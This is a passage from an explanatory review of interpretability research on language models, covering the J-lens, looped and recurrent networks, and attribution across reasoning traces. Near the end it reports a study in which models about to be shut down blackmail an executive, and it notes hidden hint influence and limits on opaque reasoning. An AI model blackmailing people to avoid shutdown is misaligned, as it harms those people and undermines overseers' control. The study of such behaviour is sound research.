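Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and find answers in a given text about as well as before. But its scores for translation, summaries and analogies fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, which it can read back as it continues.

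The tasks that failed may be the harder ones, as can also be true when a patient has a single deficit. The Spanish experiment is better evidence because naming a language isn't obviously harder than writing in it.

### What the lens favours

The J-lens can list only concepts that match a single token. In a test where a model had the chance to blackmail someone, the readout included "black" but couldn't include "blackmail". The J-lens also doesn't show how the listed words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together with no sign of which depends on which.

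Averaging introduces another bias. Suppose a component raises the score for "bank" by 1 in contexts about money and lowers it by 1 in equally common contexts about rivers. Its average effect is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the lens shows no connection between the component and the word, even though the component affects the word's score in both contexts. The lens therefore favours components with a consistent effect over components whose role depends on context, and a heterarchy may depend on these context-dependent components. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in one context.

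Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured this cancellation in Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers. Over 39 layers, derivatives from different prompts largely cancelled out, and the averaged table's top prediction matched the model's output only 2% of the time. Yet on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the same table still carried the unstated word "Italy". A few concept directions can therefore survive averaging that removes most other effects.

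This makes the noisy first third of the layers hard to interpret. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may be too far from the output for the lens to work. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open, although in one experiment they found a change at the start of the band without using the lens.

### Is there ignition?

That experiment was a response to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. They wrote one of three commentaries that Anthropic published with the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They found many parallels with the brain's workspace, including its limited capacity, wide connections and use in deliberate reasoning but not routine processing. But in their first draft, they objected that nobody had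 shown the sudden, competitive entry into the workspace that the theory predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model sentences in which one word was a blend of two country names, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed roughly in line with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache added this result to their commentary but still say ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

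A feedforward network can switch sharply between interpretations without a loop. Suppose two interpretations start with shares of 60% and 40%, and each layer squares the ratio between them. The leading share becomes 69% after one layer, 84% after two, and 96% after three. Ignition in the brain also involves activity that sustains itself and strengthens the circuits that first detected the input. The blending experiment did not test for either property.

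Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference between language models and the brain. They suggest that successive layers and the loop through generated text could partly replace it. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5. But the brain's workspace also sends its contents back to the processes that supply them, which keeps those processes from having a fixed order. A forward pass has no route back to earlier layers, so a transformer's layers remain ranked even if it has a workspace.

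### One workspace or many useful words?

In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the model contains separate modules.

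Part of the evidence for broadcasting may also come from how the lens works. It selects directions that affect what the model says in many contexts, so many components might be expected to respond to them, even if each direction affected those components in its own way. The best evidence of a shared mechanism concerns a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content between tokens. When researchers inserted a concept, the model could report it 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after these heads were removed. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues remain unconvinced, because the heads were selected by average scores and each might carry only part of the J-space.

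*MicroLens* (2026) found that a word can be available for only a few layers. Asked for the opposite of "undue", a model answered "urban" when the researchers swapped "undue" for "rural", but only at layers 18 to 20. From layer 21, the information had already reached later tokens, so a swap at the original word's position had no effect. For another pair of words, the swap failed at every layer. These results look more like information being passed on at a particular depth than information staying available throughout the band. Gurnee and colleagues usually made swaps at every token and across many layers, which would hide such a short window.

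### Replications

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary and tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with two colleagues. Nanda is persuaded that models have a "working memory" for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. His results were mixed:

| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
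| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping intermediate words in multilingual tasks | Replicated |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar, but with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the last failures may come from experimental error or a weaker model. The result for two-step facts raises a different problem. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping "France" may change the answer directly, without the model looking up a capital. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that swaps of the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. A direct effect on the answer would not explain that difference.

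Nanda's team also showed how much the vocabulary matters. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readouts of ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. These results are preliminary. A model without such tokens could do the same processing, but the J-lens would have no single token for it. Nanda adds that the lens mainly shows which intermediate results a model stores and reveals little about how it computes them.

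Results on other models also vary. One replication, on four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, reproduced five of six headline findings, most clearly in the largest model, which has 9 billion weights. *J-Space* (2026) used the spider example with the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts. This reproduces the readout but not the causal experiments. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the workspace depends on a model's size, so this failure could be due to either the model or the lens.

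*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample, using a decision task in Llama 3.1 8B. The model normally accepted in 46.7% of cases, and swapping its activity over layers 19 to 30 reduced this to zero. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate between 45.0 and 46.7%, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero. Allowing the J-space part up to 200 directions made no difference. Dividing the activity with a sparse autoencoder instead produced two parts that both had large effects, so the choice of tool partly determined where the decision seemed to take place.

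Gurnee and colleagues could reply that this decision is automatic and doesn't need the workspace. But they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, and under that definition no task could count against their account. A fair test would first classify tasks as flexible or automatic by some other measure, then remove the J-space.

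## What do the tools find in networks that loop?

Ordinary transformers have no loop within a forward pass, so testing interpretability methods on loops requires other networks, such as recurrent ones. Researchers have a good idea of what a correct explanation of a small recurrent network should contain, which makes it easier to tell when a tool has failed.

### Finding where a loop settles

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out a method for analyzing recurrent networks. It treats the activity of the whole network as a single point, h, and describes how that point moves, rather than assigning roles to individual parts. If the network's update is h(t+1) = F(h(t)), a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so F(h) = h.

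Researchers first hold the input constant and search for fixed points. They start from many states that the network visits and adjust h until F(h) − h is as close to zero as possible. They then linearise the update by replacing it near each fixed point with a Jacobian, the table of derivatives that the J-lens also uses. They use this table to work out which small deviations shrink and which grow. The network can store something at a point where every deviation shrinks. If some deviations grow, the point can be the boundary between two outcomes.

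The memory unit in the alarm circuit makes a small example. Suppose its update is

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x)

where x is the input and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The derivative at 0 is 2, so a small deviation from 0 doubles at each step. At the other two points it is about 0.17, so a deviation shrinks to a sixth of its size. The unit therefore stores one bit: it is off at −0.96 and on at 0.96, with the boundary at 0. If a flash sets x to 3 for one step, a unit that was off moves to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.95, and stays on. If a dimmer flash sets x to 1, the unit only reaches −0.72 and then falls back.

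Unlike an unrolled diagram, this explanation covers any number of steps and shows why the activity persists. It also works if a hundred units share the memory, because h can be a vector of any length. But it describes the network only near its fixed points, and it doesn't identify the weights that create them.

### A code that linear tools miss

A tool can also fail on a recurrent network because it is built on a wrong assumption about how the network stores information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Each network had to hold the whole sequence in one state vector of 48 to 1,024 numbers. While repeating the sequence, the network received each token it produced as its next input.

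In the smallest networks, a token had the same direction in the state wherever it appeared in the sequence, and its magnitude gave the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next. One would expect each position to have its own directions instead.

Their simplified model of the code shows how it works. Let the tokens A, B and C have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The network stores the first token at full strength, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The sequence B, A, C then becomes

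h = B + 0.4A + 0.16C = (0.4, 1, 0.16)

The largest number belongs to B, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as input and subtracts it, leaving (0.4, 0, 0.16), so it outputs A next. Subtracting 0.4A leaves only C.

Now suppose a researcher wants to change the second token from A to C. The usual approach is to run the network on another sequence with C in second place, then copy over only the directions that hold the second token. Here there are no such directions. Any direction that responds to the second token responds 2.5 times as strongly to the same token in first place, so copying it also brings over information about the other sequence's first token. The change that does work adds the difference between the two tokens at the right strength:

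(0.4, 1, 0.16) + 0.4(C − A) = (0, 1, 0.56)

The network reads this as B, C, C, because removing 0.4C from the last number still leaves 0.16C.

Csordás and colleagues tried both approaches on trained networks. They used training to find the best directions for the linear swaps, first for single tokens and then for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives average success rates over five networks of each size.

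| Numbers in the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear swap, single tokens | Linear swap, pairs | Onion swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The single-token swap was a harder test than the onion swap because it replaced about half of the tokens at once. Like the onion swap, the pair swap changed only one token at a time, but it still failed in the two smallest sizes.

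In networks with a 64-number state, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, did so only 4% of the time. A probe that removed each token before reading the next succeeded 97% of the time.

These failures depended on feedback as well as recurrence. Csordás and colleagues also trained recurrent networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence. At the same size, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and the pair swap worked 95% of the time. Without feedback, these networks could not peel off tokens. Limited space also matters, because giving each token a separate direction at each position would take nearly 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30.

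The onion swap also worked well in the largest networks, although these had separate directions for each position. So a successful swap doesn't show that a network uses the code the swap was based on. The gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, gave better evidence. In a large network, different gates shut sharply at different positions. In a small one, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered more weakly than the last. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, since transformers also must fit many features into limited space, but the researchers haven't tested this.

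### Plans in a recurrent puzzle player

Ordinary tools recovered much of a planning algorithm from a more complex recurrent network. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. It runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move and carries its state over from one move to the next.

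Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Probes on the network's state did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network often replaced routes that ran into an obstacle. The predicted plans became more accurate when the player had to wait for five moves.

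They then tested whether the network used these plans. On levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probes' directions to the network's state to favour the long route. The player took the long route on 90 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed. When they did the same for a box's route, the player pushed the box the long way on 56 to 81% of levels. Random directions of similar size worked on no more than 34% of levels in either test.

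In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained a closely related network in terms of its weights. The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They inspected every channel and found 59 that held parts of the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel for boxes meant that the player would push a box right from that square.

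The weights between these channels extend the plan forwards and backwards, a square or so at a time. At a wall, the network writes a negative value, and the same weights carry it back along the bad route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

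The ablation, designed for a network that loops, erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. This removed long-term memory without leaving the channel blank. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

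The channels also gave better control than probes. Changing the channels for the player's movement produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3% for the channels and 82.5% for a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

In this network the loop made the explanation shorter, because one set of weights describes every extension of every path. The researchers could also use the explanation to predict the effect of a change. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. But the network is unusually easy to study because its state has the same layout as the board. Even so, 21 of its channels still have no clear interpretation.

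### Language models that repeat their layers

A looped language model has no such layout, but fixed points still help describe it. Suppose the looped block has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 3. Starting from 0, the state at the end of each round is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6. At 6, the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6, so every round ends in the same state even though the state still moves between 3 and 6 within the round.

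Blayney and colleagues looked for this pattern in four looped models working on school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 rounds and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last round. They also compared the rounds with the stages of inference in ordinary models, using measures such as how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens.

| Model | Does it settle into a repeating cycle? | Do its rounds resemble an ordinary model's stages? |
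|---|---|---|
| Llama, with a loop added after training | Yes | Yes, the middle stages of the original Llama |
| Parcae (770 million weights) | Yes | Yes, those of a matching model trained with one round |
| Huginn (3.5 billion weights) | Yes | No |
| Ouro (1.4 billion weights) | No | Yes, within the number of rounds used in training |

Huginn and Ouro are exceptions for different reasons. Huginn settles quickly, but its attention doesn't follow the stages of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues compared it with. They attribute this to how often Huginn rescales its residual stream, which prevents the very large activations that seem to drive the stages in other models. Ouro shows familiar stages in each round, but its state keeps drifting, and the stages also drift when it runs for more rounds than it did in training.

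Blayney and colleagues used a linear approximation to explain why some models settle. They write the update as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + a non-linear part

where x is the state and e is the original input, which some models add again in every round. If the non-linear part is ignored, the state settles only if repeated multiplication by A shrinks every deviation. The relevant measure, the spectral radius of A, must be below 1. It was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three ordinary models with added loops. The approximation doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the stream.

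To test the role of stability, they trained small versions of Parcae with this value set directly, using at most 16 rounds in training. With a value of 0.25, the model's stages and predictions stayed steady up to 128 rounds. With a value of 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond 16 rounds.

Circuit analysis is easier once a loop settles, because a diagram of one late round also describes the next. The early rounds still need separate diagrams, and much of the useful computation may happen in them. On one set of science questions, the answers became easier to read from Huginn's state for about ten rounds, then got no easier.

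### Missing steps or the wrong decoder?

Huginn has two opening blocks, four that it loops through and two closing ones. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Huginn's rounds by decoding the state after each block. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the state through the two closing blocks before decoding it.

The two lenses gave very different results for the same state. After the fourth looped block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" for an arithmetic question, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first looped block, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output has an unusual form because it has to work as input to both the next round and the closing blocks. An analyst who used only one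 lens might have concluded that numbers disappear and return in every round.

Lu and colleagues then used the best combinations of lens and block to look for step-by-step reasoning. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should have 6 available before 7. They examined 67 such questions that Huginn answered correctly. In the early rounds, the final answer ranked above the intermediate result, with no sign of the expected delay. Around round 6, the order reversed on most questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

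Huginn's performance also suggests that there was little step-by-step reasoning to find. Without writing out its working, it solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 rounds and 4.9% with 32, and further rounds didn't help. With written working, it solved 24.9%. Because Huginn could barely do the task without written working, the tool's failure to find steps is weak evidence that it missed them.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models on a task with known steps. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in random order, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Training rewarded correct predictions only at the final layer and never required the model to name the intermediate nodes. A model that ran a four-layer block eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer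 model never learned it with the same training settings, but it succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate.

The looped model was easier to read than the feedforward one. Linear probes found its intermediate nodes one after another. With eight rounds for eight hops, the model advanced roughly one hop per round, while a model with only four rounds fitted several hops into each. In the feedforward model that had learned the task, the probes found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers on a four-hop question, then found all of them between layers 26 and 30.

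Activation patching supported the probe results. Sesodia and colleagues ran each of three looped models from two starting nodes on the same ring, then copied the state near the answer from one run to the other between rounds. In two of the models, copying the state after the second round or later always switched the output to the answer for the other starting node. In the third, this happened only from the sixth round on.

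But when the copied state came from a different ring, only one model in five combined the two walks correctly, so the state may hold more than the name of the current node.

The logit lens tracked every hop in only one training run for each number of rounds tested, although probes found all the hops in most runs. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have missed steps in Huginn because they didn't train probes. They also suggest that the steps may not have formed, since Huginn was trained on ordinary text with a varying number of rounds. Both explanations remain possible without probes on Huginn for a task it can do well.

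In *Agreement Rather than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether Ouro, a looped model, had lost an answer or only the ability to express it. They removed the step that rescales Ouro's state between rounds, but didn't change how the model reads out its final state. On true-or-false logic problems, the accuracy of the 2.6-billion-weight version fell from 64.2% to zero after four rounds. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had stopped producing valid answers.

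A new linear probe on the damaged model's state scored 55.6%, close to the 51.9% from a probe with shuffled labels, so the answer was not available in a simple linear form. In much smaller models with similar damage, retraining the output step recovered only a third of the lost accuracy, but retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it. This suggests that the useful information had survived in a form that linear tools could not read, although the retrained layer may have computed some of it itself.

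Small models trained without the rescaling from the start did at least as well as models trained with it. Loops therefore don't need the rescaling in general, but Ouro does because the rest of the model learned to work with it. Removing it did damage partly because the remaining parts received a signal they were not adapted to, as with the silenced region in songbirds. The loop makes the damage harder to contain because the altered state goes back through the same layers in every round.

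### The same layers doing different jobs

Recurrence also makes it harder for researchers to label a part by its function, because a layer in a loop runs several times and its function may change between rounds even though its weights do not.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found such changes in small looped models trained to follow links between nodes. A model given eight rounds to follow eight links moved mainly one node per round on some inputs and two on others. A model with only six rounds advanced at an uneven pace. Both stayed on the final node when run for extra rounds. A diagram that labelled the block "move one step" would be right for only some rounds.

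They then showed that the state entering a round can determine what the block does. They froze all the model's weights and trained a linear map to adjust the state before one extra round. The map worked on each token separately, so it couldn't follow a link by itself. With one map, the block moved one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map, and with another it moved two nodes in 98.2%. The maps worked less well in sequence. After eight rounds with a mixture of the two, only 10.1% of answers were correct.

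The models' choice depended in large part on where attention heads attended. Suppose node C leads to D in one graph and to E in another. If researchers copy only a head's attention pattern from the first graph into the second, the head should attend to C and retrieve E, so the answer should be E. If they copy the head's output instead, the answer should be D. The models gave the expected answer in 77.8% of cases when attention was copied and 80.9% when output was copied.

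Wu and colleagues repeated the test in Ouro, after training it briefly on a task about people passing a letter. With one of their linear maps, Ouro correctly answered 251 of 256 questions that required eight passes, and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the run with the map was enough to get 248 right. An attribution graph with frozen attention would leave out what selected the operation. This matters more in a loop, where the same weights can perform several operations.

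Layer 1 still runs before layer 2 within each round of these experiments, but each layer influences the other across rounds, so neither is simply upstream. A useful label for a layer would need to include the round or, better, the kind of state that makes the layer perform each operation.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Other models loop from one token position to the next. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), examines two methods for training such models, Coconut and CODI. Before answering, a model trained with either method uses the vector from its last layer as its next input, without turning it into a word. The vector can therefore carry information from the top layer back to the bottom one. The models in the study do this six times.

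Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed these extra vectors. On two sets of logic problems, stopping the process early almost never changed the answer, even when the models used no vectors at all. Earlier work had proposed that the vectors let a model search many paths in parallel on these problems. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models on the same data and let them answer with or without the vectors, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These models' better performance on logic problems therefore seems to come from their training, so a detailed explanation of the vectors would have described something the models didn't need.

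On arithmetic problems, the models did use the vectors. One problem was to work out how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gave 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-scoring words for each vector for a complete correct solution. When the solution could also include numbers from the question, they found one for 65 to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, but only 24 to 36% of wrong ones. They found solutions to unrelated problems 2 to 8% of the time.

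They also looked for solutions without knowing the right one in advance. They guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. In the most readable model, they found a full chain of such calculations for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% when each step had to pass all three.

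These results show that a loop can contain readable steps, but they don't prove that the models use the decoded numbers. The models also learned from written step-by-step solutions, which may have encouraged vectors that resemble words. A model that learned to reason this way without written examples might be much harder to decode.

### Which models loop?

The looped models in these studies are far smaller than leading commercial models. Viakhirev and colleagues list three recent projects that brought looping to the scale of language models. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The Ouro models have up to 2.6 billion weights and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The third project is a method for adding loops to pretrained models.

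None of these is a leading commercial model. Companies rarely publish the full design of their best models, so some of those could loop without the public knowing. When a model's design is public, it is easy to check for a loop by looking for a repeated block in the code that runs the model.

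## What does analysis of a single forward pass miss when a model writes many tokens?

Even a model without looped layers runs in a loop when it writes more than one token. After each forward pass, the software picks a token from the model's predictions, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the input for the next pass. Many models now write hundreds of sentences of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and an attribution graph explains only one token of that trace.

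### Two routes between passes

A model carries information from one forward pass to the next through the token it chooses and through the KV cache, which does not appear in the text. The cache stores the keys and values that the model calculates at every layer and position. Keys help determine where later tokens attend, and values hold the information those tokens receive. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) examines how shrinking the cache affects reasoning.

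A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while the stored activity at the same position contains thousands of numbers. *KV-PRM* (2026) argues that this activity holds far more information per position than text does, assuming that models represent features as linear directions. But stored information can only move up through the layers. If layer 20 computes a result, later positions can read it from layer 21 onwards, but layer 1 can only receive it if the model outputs it as text.

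Suppose a 32-layer model reads "3 × 4 + 5 − 2 =" and writes "12", "17" and "15", each as one token. Layer 20 computes the 12 at the equals sign, then computes the 17 in the next forward pass.

| Influence | Route | First layer where it can act |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt on "12" | Stored activity | 1 |
| The written "12" on "17" | Visible text | 1 |
| The 12 that layer 20 worked out, on "17" | Stored activity | 21 |
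| The written "17" on "15" | Visible text | 1 |
| The 17 that layer 20 worked out, on "15" | Stored activity | 21 |

A researcher could find out which route the model used by changing the written "12" to "13" while keeping the stored activity at the equals sign unchanged. If the next token becomes "18", the model relied on the text, and if it stays "17", the model relied on the stored activity.

Stored activity adds little to the number of steps a model can take in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated the longest chain of simple operations that can occur without passing through a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11322 + 20 log₂T operations, where T is the length of the text, so doubling the text adds only 20 to this limit. Any longer chain has to pass through written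 tokens.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Low depth doesn't guarantee that the text is understandable, because their measure treats written tokens as readable based on how the model was first trained, even if later training makes its reasoning hard to follow.

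### What a graph for one token leaves out

The attribution graph for "15" can include features at the equals sign and at "12", because attention reads stored activity from both positions. But the written "12" and "17" are fixed inputs to this graph, just as they would be if a user had typed them. Explaining why the model wrote them takes two more graphs, one for each number.

If every sentence in a trace can influence every later one, each extra sentence doubles the number of paths from the first sentence to the last. A trace of three sentences has two paths, one direct and one through the middle sentence. A trace of 144 sentences has 2¹⁴² paths, or about 6 × 10⁴².

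Researchers don't have to list these paths to add up their influence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw one graph over all the tokens in the prompt and the output. To get the total influence Y from the table of direct influences A, they use the same sum with which Ameisen and colleagues prune graphs within one pass:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

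Suppose 0.1 of the influence on an answer token comes directly from a word in the prompt and 0.9 comes from a reasoning token, which itself gets 0.8 of its influence from the same word. The word's total influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, but analyzing the answer token alone would give only the direct 0.1.

Walker and Ewetz found that adding indirect influence made attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. But their method sets negative influences to zero, so it gives no credit to a step that mattered because it ruled out a wrong answer. They present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

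In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a standard attribution method misses when a model reasons before answering. They asked Qwen 3 8B to find several items scattered through a long text. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The share of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%.

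The attribution may be correct, since the answer may depend most directly on the reasoning, but it doesn't show which parts of the prompt the reasoning depended on. Pan and colleagues therefore trace the influence back again from the most important reasoning tokens. Other researchers extend circuit tracing instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines graphs of selected tokens into one for each sentence.

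### Taking the sentence as the unit

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single forward pass is too small a unit for studying reasoning, and analyzes sentences instead. The study uses ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25 to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

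Researchers measured a sentence's importance by having the model finish the trace 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compared the two sets of answers, leaving out cases where the model had replaced the sentence with a similar one in meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

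In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, using four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

Earlier studies often stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This method misses the importance of sentence 13, because by then the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't yet done the calculation. Across the 20 traces, the method ranked calculations as most important.

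Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods should disagree somewhat, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. Still, the correlation is too weak for one method to replace the other.

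Blocking attention can also leave a sentence's influence in place. In *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, Chang (2026) stopped the model from attending to an earlier piece of text at one uncertain point in its reasoning. Chang notes that later positions may already contain information from that piece, which the model can still use. In four small models, the measured effects were concentrated in a few pieces, with the top 5% accounting for 23 to 28% of the total.

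### When a deleted step comes back

If a researcher deletes a reasoning step and the model writes it again later, the answer may not change even though it depends on that step. This resembles self-repair within a forward pass, except that the replacement appears in the text. Keeping the later text fixed doesn't solve the problem, because the model wrote that text with the deleted step in its context.

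In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content of a sentence stayed out of the rest of the trace. They called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. In their scenario, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. For each of four models, they studied 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the removed content did not return, sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect than other types. Sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed the model's decisions. So the model's stated wish to survive doesn't seem to have driven the blackmail, although a motive could have influenced the decision without appearing in the text.

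Macar and colleagues also tested whether a hint could influence a model's answer through the reasoning text alone. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of this trace, and let it continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

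The model had to recalculate its stored activity without the hint, so the influence must have come through the text. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Such a trace might have pushed the model towards that answer even if it had been written without a hint.

### Cheaper tests and the appearance of importance

Resampling a 144-sentence trace 100 times per sentence takes 14,400 completions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing one sentence at a time and measuring the probability the model assigns to each of the original later sentences. This takes about one forward pass per sentence. On school mathematics problems, the method predicted the effects of removals up to 15 to 30% better than blocking attention did, depending on the model.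 It can explain why a particular sentence followed from earlier ones, but it can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer another way.

Reading the trace takes even less work, but it's a poor guide to which steps matter. In one example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a geometry problem twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues generated 50 completions per step and found that steps with large effects were fairly rare. Other language models had trouble identifying these steps from the text, especially in correct solutions.

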